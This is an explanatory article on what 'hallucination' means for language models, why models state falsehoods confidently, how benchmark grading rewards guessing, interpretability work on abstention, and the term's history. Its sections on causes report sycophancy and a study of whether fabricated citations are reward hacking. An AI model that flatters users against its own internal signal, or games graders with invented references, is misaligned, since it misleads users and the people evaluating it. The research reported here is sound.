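# "Hallucination" as a word for false statements by language models, and the case for human checking in education

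## What counts as a hallucination

In artificial intelligence, "hallucination" is the common name for a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a theoretical paper, quotes *Merriam-Webster*'s definition of this sense as "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm." Researchers have not agreed on a definition, and many object to the word itself, which they borrowed from psychology. A neutral term is "false statement," meaning a claim in a model's output that does not match the facts.

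A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. They then train it further on sample answers and human ratings so that it behaves like an assistant. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define the result of the first stage as a probability distribution over text. Models get so much right because true sentences are often probable, but false sentences can be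 probable too.

A language model may answer using only what training left in its internal numbers, which are loosely its memory, or it may work from a document the user supplies. Many chatbots can also search the web or a database and add what they find to the text they are working from, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Search helps a great deal with questions of fact, but Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that even with perfect retrieval, a model may misread what it retrieves or fail to settle a conflict between two documents.

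### Four answers to one request

Suppose a student writing about school start times asks a chatbot for a study of whether starting later improves exam marks. Suppose also that one such study exists, and that it found students slept longer but their marks did not change.

The chatbot may return a title, three authors and a journal for a paper that does not exist, which is fabrication. Or it may name the real paper but report that marks went up when they were unchanged, which is falsification. (Both terms come from the rules on research misconduct.) If the student uploads the paper and asks for a summary, the chatbot may write that marks went up although they are unchanged in the uploaded text. When asked for a paper, it may also abstain by replying "I don't know of one".

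*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides hallucinations into factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the text or instructions the model received or with earlier steps in its own output. Later surveys still use this classification. Factuality errors include contradictions of a known fact, such as the claim that Edison invented the telephone, and fabrications, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. The student's misreported paper is a contradiction, and the invented paper is a fabrication.

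The factuality and faithfulness tests can give different results for the same sentence. "Marks went up" is a factuality error when produced from memory, and also a faithfulness error when it appears in a summary of the uploaded paper. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the reply dates it to 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text. *The Map of Misbelief* treats this as a flaw in the classification, which it says confuses the source of an error with the standard for judging it. The example is at least as good a reason to keep both tests, since neither alone describes what happened.

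An older pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic, became established in research on automatic summaries. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to mark every unsupported stretch of text in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, some written by journalists and the rest by four computer systems. An intrinsic hallucination garbles material from the article. An extrinsic one adds material the article does not contain. They found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Those systems were far weaker than today's, so the percentages are out of date. It still matters that a true addition could count as a hallucination. In one example, a system correctly gave 2016 as the year of a London mayoral election, though the article never mentioned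 the year.

So "hallucinated" did not originally mean "false". *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) still defined faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination, and noted that some researchers took the source text itself as "the fact", in which case factuality and faithfulness are the same thing. Later authors kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changed the definitions. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that does not fit the model's training data. Kalai and colleagues define it as one that does not fit the training data or external reality. If a summary of the student's paper names the town where the trial took place, and the paper does not, Maynez and colleagues would call the addition extrinsic. Under Bang and colleagues'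 definition, the answer depends on what the training data contained.

When a language model lacks the answer to a question, it can abstain instead of making a false statement. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. "I don't know" would have been the right output each time, although a model that gave this output to every question would be useless despite making no errors.

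Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated chatbot attaches 80% confidence to each of a hundred references, about eighty of them should exist. A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. A model that is right three times in ten is perfectly calibrated if it has 30% confidence in each answer. Calibration helps students only if the answer shows how confident the model is.

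### Errors that some authors include

A model can have all the facts it needs and still reason incorrectly. For example, a chatbot might wrongly average the marks that an uploaded paper lists for four schools. Huang and colleagues count such mistakes as faithfulness errors, and so as hallucinations, though most people would call this one an arithmetic mistake. Their example is a worked equation that reaches 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3. Kalai and colleagues also use a counting mistake, the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", to illustrate intrinsic hallucination. Liu and colleagues want a narrower use of the word. If an automated agent has correct information about its situation but chooses a bad action, they call that a planning error rather than a hallucination.

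Common misconceptions divide authors more sharply. Much of the text that models learn from credits Edison with inventing the light bulb, but he improved earlier designs. A model that repeats the claim has reproduced its training data accurately. Huang and colleagues classify this as a hallucination, which they call an "imitative falsehood". Bang and colleagues exclude it because the training data support the claim, and they treat outdated knowledge the same way. In their example, after the 2024 Paris games, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. They class this as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. Huang and colleagues discuss outdated answers as hallucinations that occur when a question falls outside a model's knowledge. For the student, the equivalent would be a paper that its journal retracted after the model's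 training ended.

Bang and colleagues have a practical reason for separating hallucinations from outdated answers. A model can avoid hallucinating, in their sense, by declining to answer, which adds no knowledge, while new documents can correct an outdated answer. A developer who treats the two as the same problem may apply the wrong remedy. The distinction matters much less to a student, who has a wrong answer either way.

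Deliberate deception requires an intent to mislead, whereas *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, describes AI hallucinations as unintentional and distinguishes them from human misinformation. Hallucination is harder to distinguish from deception when training rewards false answers. Huang and colleagues list sycophancy among the causes of hallucination. A sycophantic model gives the answer the user seems to want, even when its internal activity carries a signal that the answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition. They reserve "hallucination" for a wrong internal picture of the world and use "incentive errors" for cases where training has taught an uncertain model to sound sure.

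That exclusion is difficult to maintain. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucinations to such incentives, since most tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know". On their account, errors caused by these incentives are the ordinary case. The formal test that Liu and colleagues propose does not exclude these errors, because it checks only whether an output contains a claim that is false by a chosen standard. It counts a confident wrong guess as a hallucination, along with a false claim that comes from a wrong internal picture.

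### A survey of definitions, and the definitions since

In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) survey how people used the word when it first became well known. They searched fourteen databases, including PubMed, Scopus and IEEE Xplore, for work from January 2013 to 1 October 2023 and found 3,753 matching records. After checking these by hand, they kept the 333 that defined the term for language models, either in their own words or by citing another paper. Academia (88) and health (82) account for just over half of the 333. They found hardly any definitions outside computer science from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

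Their main finding is that no consistent definition exists, and that the features authors attach to the word sometimes contradict one another. Of three papers on machine translation, one describes the faulty output as fluent but irrelevant, another as fluent but inadequate, and the third as abnormal and unrelated to the source. A fourth paper applies the word to any translation that contains more information than the reference version, and a fifth applies it to the general tendency of models to generate false statements.

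The review is better evidence that definitions vary than of how much they vary. The team used different search terms for different databases and cut 17,000 Google Scholar hits to 89 by requiring exact phrases. The review's tables count definitions by field, not by content, so a reader cannot tell whether the 333 definitions are evenly divided or mostly agree. The team also used ChatGPT 3.5 to condense each field's definitions into key points. These summaries are very similar, and nearly all include departure from factual accuracy. The similarity may reflect real agreement among the definitions or the way ChatGPT 3.5 summarizes.

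*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) sorts 91 papers on text models by how they define hallucination. All 91 have "hallucination" in the title and come from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. In 40% of them, a hallucination was any factually incorrect output, however confident; in 35%, it was a confident error; in 21%, it was output unfaithful to a supplied text; and in 4%, it was output that contradicts itself. No definition had a majority even among these specialists, though the sample is too different from that of Maleki and colleagues to show a trend. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Of these, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work.

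They propose counting only confident wrong answers as hallucinations. "I don't know" does not count, and neither does "I am not sure, but maybe", because both give the reader a reason to check. This definition suits the student's situation well, because an invented reference does the most harm when nothing in the reply marks it as doubtful. Their measurement procedure suits it less well, because it puts the same question to a model in about ten different wordings and then labels the question, not the individual answer. If the student reads a confident wrong answer, but the model expresses doubt under one other wording and is never right under any, the question is labelled "uncertainty" and the wrong answer is not counted as a hallucination.

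OpenAI's usage is close to this but looser. *Why language models hallucinate*, its web page accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues, first describes hallucinations as cases where a model confidently generates an untrue answer. It later describes them as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which doesn't mention confidence.

Other recent papers define hallucination in different ways. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the division into factuality and faithfulness. *HAD* (2025) combines the two, adds that the output must appear credible, and lists eleven types. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, also includes nonsensical replies and ethical violations. Cossio's formal definition covers any departure from the single correct output, so every wrong answer is a hallucination. *Innovation*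 (2026), a mathematical paper, uses a framework in which a model that learned from Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. This framework would count a true statement missing from Wikipedia as a hallucination, but not an error copied from it.

In *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination" in a very narrow sense, to mean a realistic-looking abnormality that the software has added to a scan. If the software erases a real lesion, they call that an illusion, however dangerous it may be to the patient. For the student, the rough equivalent would be to count the invented paper as a hallucination, but not a summary that omits a real paper's main result.

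Liu and colleagues offer their definition as a common frame for existing ones rather than a replacement. They ask researchers to state three things: what they take as the truth, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. In their example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might mark it correct. If a developer claims a 40% reduction in hallucinations, the meaning of that figure is unclear unless the developer says which of these standards it used.

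## How a model comes to state a falsehood with confidence

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, leaves it with a tendency to produce certain kinds of false statement. In their account, later training should remove that tendency, but developers judge their models with tests that score guessing higher than abstaining. A revised version for *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), added experiments on four commercial models.

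### False statements from pretraining

Training text contains errors, and models repeat some of them. But Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained on text without any errors would still make false statements.

The proof compares writing a valid statement with recognizing one. Imagine a test that mixes valid statements from the same source as the training text with an equal number of plausible errors, picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as "valid" if its probability is above a cutoff and as an "error" if it is not. The cutoff is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

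error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of the test it gets wrong. V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of errors, so V/E is small when errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how much probability the model and the training text place above the cutoff. Pretraining tends to make δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

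Both kinds of mistake on the test imply false output. If an error lies above the cutoff, the model gives it a fairly high probability and will sometimes produce it. If valid statements lie below the cutoff, the model gives them too little probability. Suppose these statements make up 20% of the training text. When δ is small, about 20% of the model's output also falls below the cutoff. The valid statements can make up only a little of that output, so most of it is false.

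A model therefore makes the most errors where no pattern separates true statements from false ones. Pretrained models seldom misspell words, because spelling follows patterns. On OpenAI's web page, Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to labelling photographs of pets with the animals' birthdays instead of "cat" or "dog". Because birthdays follow no pattern, the program would make errors however advanced it was.

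For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after pretraining should be at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This result builds on Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed by counting the items that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear once, then about a fifth of later questions will concern people whose birthdays never appeared. A pretrained model can only guess at those, so the result holds even if one mention is enough to learn from.

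The 20% is approximate. The full bound subtracts δ and two other terms. One is small and depends on the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday). The other is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. Even if δ is zero, when 20% of the examples are one-offs, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion examples but less than 8% with a million.

The result also makes the strong assumptions that each fact is random and unrelated to every other, that it has one correct answer and one way to write it, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where the training text is flawed or a fact can take several forms. Models should make fewer errors on facts that follow a pattern, such as a person's nationality, which they can often infer from the name. The earlier theory in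 *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is further limited because its framework, which *Innovation* also uses, has no notion of truth.

The result about one-offs is a poor fit for the academic references the student needs. Authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, and other authors cite them, so few papers should appear only once. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 version and suggest another cause, that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The general theorem allows for this, because a model can fail to separate true from false even when its training text contains the answer. But the theorem gives only a lower bound on errors, so it does little to explain why references in particular go wrong.

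Letter counting is a clearer case of a model poorly suited to its task. DeepSeek-V3, which miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", receives the word as a few tokens, something like D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

### Why tests reward guessing

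Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could score a 3 or 4 and a reply containing factual errors a 5 or 6.

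They propose adding a rule to each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, while a right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If q is the chance of being right, the average score for answering is:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when q is greater than t, so answering raises the average score only when confidence is above the stated threshold. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A guess at 30% confidence then scores an average of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points.

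| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score at 30% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and the American SAT once did it. The new idea is to state the penalty in the question and apply it to the tests developers already compete on, instead of adding more specialized tests for hallucination.

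Which of two OpenAI models ranks higher depends on the scoring. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but with a one-point penalty for each error it scores −56 per hundred questions, against −5 for GPT-5-mini. When told that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini guessed at almost every question, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's.

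The same team then tested a simple way to reduce false answers on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Errors fell, but so did accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. (Where errors cost nothing, it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

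Without the consistency check, all four models in the experiment also scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. This is a difficulty for the proposal, because it shows that stating the penalty does not by itself stop a model from guessing.

A leaderboard affects a model only indirectly, because developers consult its scores when choosing data, methods and versions to release. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes a test's use as a scoreboard from its use as a training signal, where the incentive to guess acts on the model itself. Human ratings may also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people whose ratings guide training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

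### What happens inside the model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has looked for the internal steps that lead a model to invent an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. They broke its activity into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a recognizable concept, and traced how some features strengthen or weaken others. A group of features that work together like this is called a circuit.

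One test used an unknown name, Michael Batkin. When Haiku had to continue the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it added "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku replied with an apology that it could find no record of him. The team traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any chat. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features associated with known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replied "Basketball". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes declining to answer as Claude's default.

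The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, Haiku named a sport at random, such as chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

The same circuit can misfire without researchers interfering with it. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. The features for known names were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the team suppressed the known-name features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It also declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.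 A familiar name can switch off the default refusal even when the model has no paper to connect with it, and once the model has begun to answer, it fills in a plausible title. The student may therefore be more likely to get a false reference when asking for work by a prominent sleep researcher than by an obscure one.

This is strong evidence about a few prompts in one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and it studies a simplified replacement for the model. Some results did not fit their explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, and the researchers generally had to make their changes much stronger than the features' natural activity. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

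*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) examined ten other models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It measured whether each model leaned towards answering or abstaining just before the first word of each reply. The lean separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average score of 0.81 on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Even so, the models leaned towards answering an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

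In these models, parts that favour answering act early, while parts that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. Haiku, by contrast, appears to abstain by default. The mechanism may vary between models, or the two methods may detect different parts of it. In both studies, the model has some information about whether it can answer, but answers anyway.

### What search changes

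A model with search can look up a fact when it is needed. If the student's chatbot finds the one real study of school start times on the web, it can copy the title and authors, which is much easier than producing them from memory. It then matters little whether the paper appeared once, often or never in the training data.

Search does not prevent every error. It may find nothing, and Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when that happens. It may also find a page that is wrong. It does little to prevent miscalculations, such as a wrong average of figures the model already has. And since a model can misread what it retrieves, the chatbot may link to the real study and still wrongly report that marks went up. Search should therefore do more to prevent fabrication than falsification.

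### Objections and later tests

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the idea that incentives are the root cause. They argue that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, links words to other words and not to the world. It must always produce some continuation, so it has no real alternative to guessing, and its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether a statement is true. In their view, better grading might teach a model to produce "I don't know" more often, but could not teach it when that answer is appropriate. As evidence, they report that their own "Licensing Oracle", an outside program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks any that fail, prevented all false answers in their tests.

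Part of this objection is consistent with the account of Kalai and colleagues, who also trace the origin of false statements to the statistics of text and blame grading for the failure of later training to remove them. A model that must always produce text can still abstain, because "I don't know" is also text. The claim that a model has no internal basis for abstaining is hard to square with the findings of Lindsey and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues, which show that an internal signal exists, though it is imperfect. The Licensing Oracle shows that an outside check can work where someone has already compiled the relevant facts, but it doesn't rule out other methods.

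The best test of whether grading causes the guessing is to change the rewards during training. An earlier team tried this by putting a confidence target in each prompt and penalizing errors to match, but their model ignored the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The usual training method compares several answers to the same question and divides their scores by the spread within the group. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, this division cancels the size of the penalty, so a 9-point penalty for an error has the same effect as a 1-point penalty.

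He and colleagues removed the division. Very large penalties then made training unstable, so they also gradually scaled down the rewards and penalties at high targets, which leaves the best choice for each question unchanged. Their main experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model and eight sets of questions. As the target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. So changing the rewards does affect how readily a model guesses. The model still fell short of the 90% target, and a program could check the answers to these questions, unlike the answers to much of what students ask.

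Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for the effect of incentives in openly available models. "Reward hacking" means scoring well on a measure while failing at what it is supposed to measure, and an invented citation looks as good as a real one to a grader who never checks it. After registering his predictions, Naboulsi put 900 questions to twelve versions of these models, some from before the later stages of training and some from after. The rate of fabrication was 4.8% before later training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the fully trained versions but not in the pretrained ones. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect.

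Naboulsi compared questions that had a real but obscure source with questions that had no correct source. He reasoned that a model would respond to both in the same way if it lacked the knowledge, but differently if it was responding to rewards. He predicted that later training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but this important prediction failed. He concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since a model following a request for citations could produce the same results. Still, the study makes it hard to attribute invented references to pretraining alone. The incentive account is plausible and partly confirmed by this study and the work of He and colleagues, but neither directly measures how much existing false output comes from grading.

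### Which errors are inevitable

Kalai and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that hallucinations are not inevitable. Their bound applies to pretrained models whose probabilities match the training text. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Some readers nonetheless took the paper as proof that hallucinations can never be eliminated. *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a guide from the Illinois Institute of Technology's library, cites it and states, "We now know that LLM hallucinations are inevitable".

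Such a program is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because its output looks nothing like ordinary text. This doesn't harm users, for whom calibration means that confidence matches accuracy. No program can answer everything correctly, because some facts are not recorded anywhere and some questions have no answer. A model can abstain in both cases, so a gap in its knowledge need not lead to a false statement.

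The lookup program proves the point only in principle, since nobody would want it as an assistant. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A developer can always reduce false statements by making a model abstain more, but the model will then also withhold some answers that would have been right.

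That loss depends on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models usually reported lower confidence for wrong answers, but one version of DeepSeek reported nearly the same confidence for right and wrong answers. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, some wrong answers to both sets of factual questions also had high confidence scores. A model's wording is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), about three-quarters of wrong answers contained no hedge. Answers without a hedge were still wrong 40% of the time, compared with 64% for hedged answers.

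Even a perfectly calibrated model, one that judges its own reliability correctly, would make some confident errors. If it answers only when it is 95% sure, it will be wrong in about one answer out of twenty. It could avoid those errors only by declining to answer whenever it was less than certain. Overconfidence, where a model sounds surer than its record justifies, is not inevitable in the same way. If a chatbot presents an invented reference as certain when it had a 30% chance of being right, better training could have prevented the error.

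## Where the word came from and whether it serves the industry

Researchers wrote of "hallucination" in computer programs about forty years before ChatGPT. Some used the word for a mistake, others for a useful technique. This history is relevant to the common accusation that AI companies gave their products' errors a flattering name. The accusation combines three claims that need different evidence: that companies coined the word to mislead, that they benefit from it, and that it changes what the public believes about AI.

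### Early uses in text and images

In *Why “Hallucination”?*, Pearson (2024) went through early papers and technical reports to find out how computer scientists first used the word. The oldest use he discusses is by John Tait, who submitted his doctoral thesis at Cambridge in December 1982.

Tait was criticizing FRUMP, a Yale program that skimmed stories from a news wire and summarized them. *Topic Identification Techniques for Predictive Language Analysers*, his conference paper from the same year, explains how such programs work. They hold ready-made patterns for familiar situations and check whether an incoming text follows one of them. In his example, Jack takes a can of tuna off a shelf, puts it in his basket, pays for it and goes home. The word "tuna" calls up patterns for eating in a restaurant, shopping in a supermarket and preparing a meal in a kitchen. Tait's own program, Scrabble,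 compares each pattern with the story sentence by sentence and drops a pattern once its failed predictions outnumber its successful ones. It drops the restaurant pattern after the first sentence and the kitchen pattern after the third, which leaves the supermarket pattern.

A program that matches a text to the wrong pattern will summarize a story that isn't in the text. Tait called this "the hallucination of matches", because FRUMP in effect saw a text that fitted its expectations, "regardless of what the input text actually says". FRUMP's developer had described the program as robust, but Tait could not see how that word applied to a system that got a text completely wrong and gave no sign of difficulty. He thought the program should probably produce no analysis in such cases and indicate that it could not process the text.

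Tait had a rival program to promote, called Scrabble. The abstract of his thesis, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, presents it as much less likely than some earlier systems to produce misleading summaries. So in the earliest case Pearson found, one researcher used "hallucination" to criticize another's work.

Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, used "hallucination" for something he wanted to happen. (Some accounts date the thesis to 1985. Its title page gives 1986 but says he submitted it on 2 September 1985.) Fingerprint images are noisy. Sweat pores leave holes in the ridges, and false bridges join separate ridges. A computer can mistake these flaws for the branches and ridge endings it needs to match prints.

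Mjolsness planned to remove the noise in two stages. He would first build a network of simple units that adjusted to one another until they settled into a stable pattern. He would arrange the connections so that every stable pattern looked like a clean fingerprint. Even random input should then produce something like a fingerprint, and he called this stage "hallucination". He would next modify the network so that a real, noisy print led to a clean pattern close to the original. The method worked on idealized one-dimensional slices of a print, but he did not get it to work satisfactorily on whole images.

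Baker and Kanade (2000) used the word in a similar sense in *Hallucinating Faces*, a conference paper they first issued as a technical report in 1999. They wanted to enlarge the tiny faces in surveillance footage. Their program compares each part of a small face with the same part of several hundred training faces, finds the closest match and copies its fine detail. It also keeps the result consistent with the original small image. A face of 12 by 16 pixels becomes one of 96 by 128, which has 64 times as many pixels. They wrote that the extra pixels are "in effect, hallucinated", and they called the whole method "our hallucination algorithm".

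Pearson reasonably concludes from such work that in image processing "hallucination" described both the process and all of its output, good or bad. He also describes these technologies as indifferent to truth, but that does not fit Baker and Kanade's work. They compared their enlarged faces with the original sharp photographs, pixel by pixel, and found that their program made much smaller errors than a standard enlargement method. On photographs of other things, it did worse than the standard method.

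Baker and Kanade also made an observation about enlarged pictures that applies to chatbots. Enlarging a picture adds no new information about the person in it, but they thought viewers would be "much more confident" about whether they had seen that person before when shown the sharper version. They listed this as a reason the method is useful to people, but extra confidence is useful only if the added detail is right.

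Some scientists still use "hallucination" for a technique. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington uses the word for designing proteins that do not occur in nature. When Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on protein design, the Nobel committee avoided the word and referred to "imaginative protein creation". In medical imaging, however, Xia and colleagues use it for a false abnormality that software adds to a scan. The contrast between images and text is less clear now than it was in the early work.

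### From research papers to the dictionary

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015), written before the present generation of chatbots, describes small neural networks trained to write one character at a time. A network trained on Wikipedia produced a web address that does not exist, and Karpathy commented that "the model just hallucinated it". Another, trained on an algebraic geometry textbook, produced a page of convincing nonsense that he captioned "More hallucinated algebraic geometry".

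Karpathy meant no criticism by the word, since these networks only had to imitate the look of their training text. He was impressed that the Wikipedia network had learned to close its brackets. In the caption, the word refers to the entire page and describes what the network was supposed to do, as it does in the work on fingerprints and faces. Pearson finds no sign that the image researchers' sense spread to work on text. Karpathy's blog post is a small exception, although he gives no source for the word.

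Three years later, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues at Google applied the word to translations "completely untethered from the source material" in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018). They called such output highly pathological and warned that it damages users' trust. They also showed that adding altered examples to the training data made it significantly less frequent. Work on older translation systems had already used the word for a failure in the 2000s.

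A translation with no connection to its source is obviously wrong to anyone who can read both languages. When companies began to use "hallucination" for chatbots, they applied it to errors that a reader could easily miss. In July 2021, Facebook AI Research's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021) announced a chatbot that could search the internet. According to the announcement, OpenAI's GPT-3 and the first BlenderBot "infamously hallucinate knowledge", meaning that they confidently state incorrect information. The fault was evidently already notorious among researchers sixteen months before ChatGPT was released.

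The announcement treated outdated knowledge as a separate problem. Both models still placed the American footballer Tom Brady with the New England Patriots, which he had left. Four years later, Bang and colleagues, some of them at the same company, made the same distinction in their definition.

On 15 November 2022 the company, by then called Meta, released Galactica, a model for scientific writing. It came with a warning that "Language Models are prone to hallucinate text." When a user asked for a paper on creating avatars, Galactica cited a nonexistent article and attributed it to a real researcher in the field. Meta withdrew the model after two days because of inaccurate and offensive output. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and within months the word was familiar to newspaper readers. In 2023 the Cambridge Dictionary added the new sense and made "hallucinate" its word of the year.

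By then people had begun to misdate the word's use for chatbots. In August 2023 AuntMinnie, a news site for radiologists, repeated a claim that this sense came from Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter who had used the word in an article of 16 February 2023 about his conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Facebook's laboratory had applied it to chatbots nineteen months before that article, and Tait had applied it to a program that read text before Roose was born or while he was very young.

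The data scientist Chris von Csefalvay (2025), in *Just noise in the neurons*, writes that, as far as he can tell, the term comes from Baker and Kanade. That is closer to the origin, but the term was in use about seventeen years earlier.

### The claim that companies coined it

In 2023 the writer Naomi Klein published an essay titled "AI Machines Aren't 'Hallucinating.' But Their Makers Are". As Pearson quotes her, the "architects and boosters" of generative AI settled on the word "hallucination", which lets them admit that their machines are fallible while "feeding the sector's most cherished mythology", that they are creating a new kind of mind. Ordinary words for a fault, such as "error", don't support that mythology.

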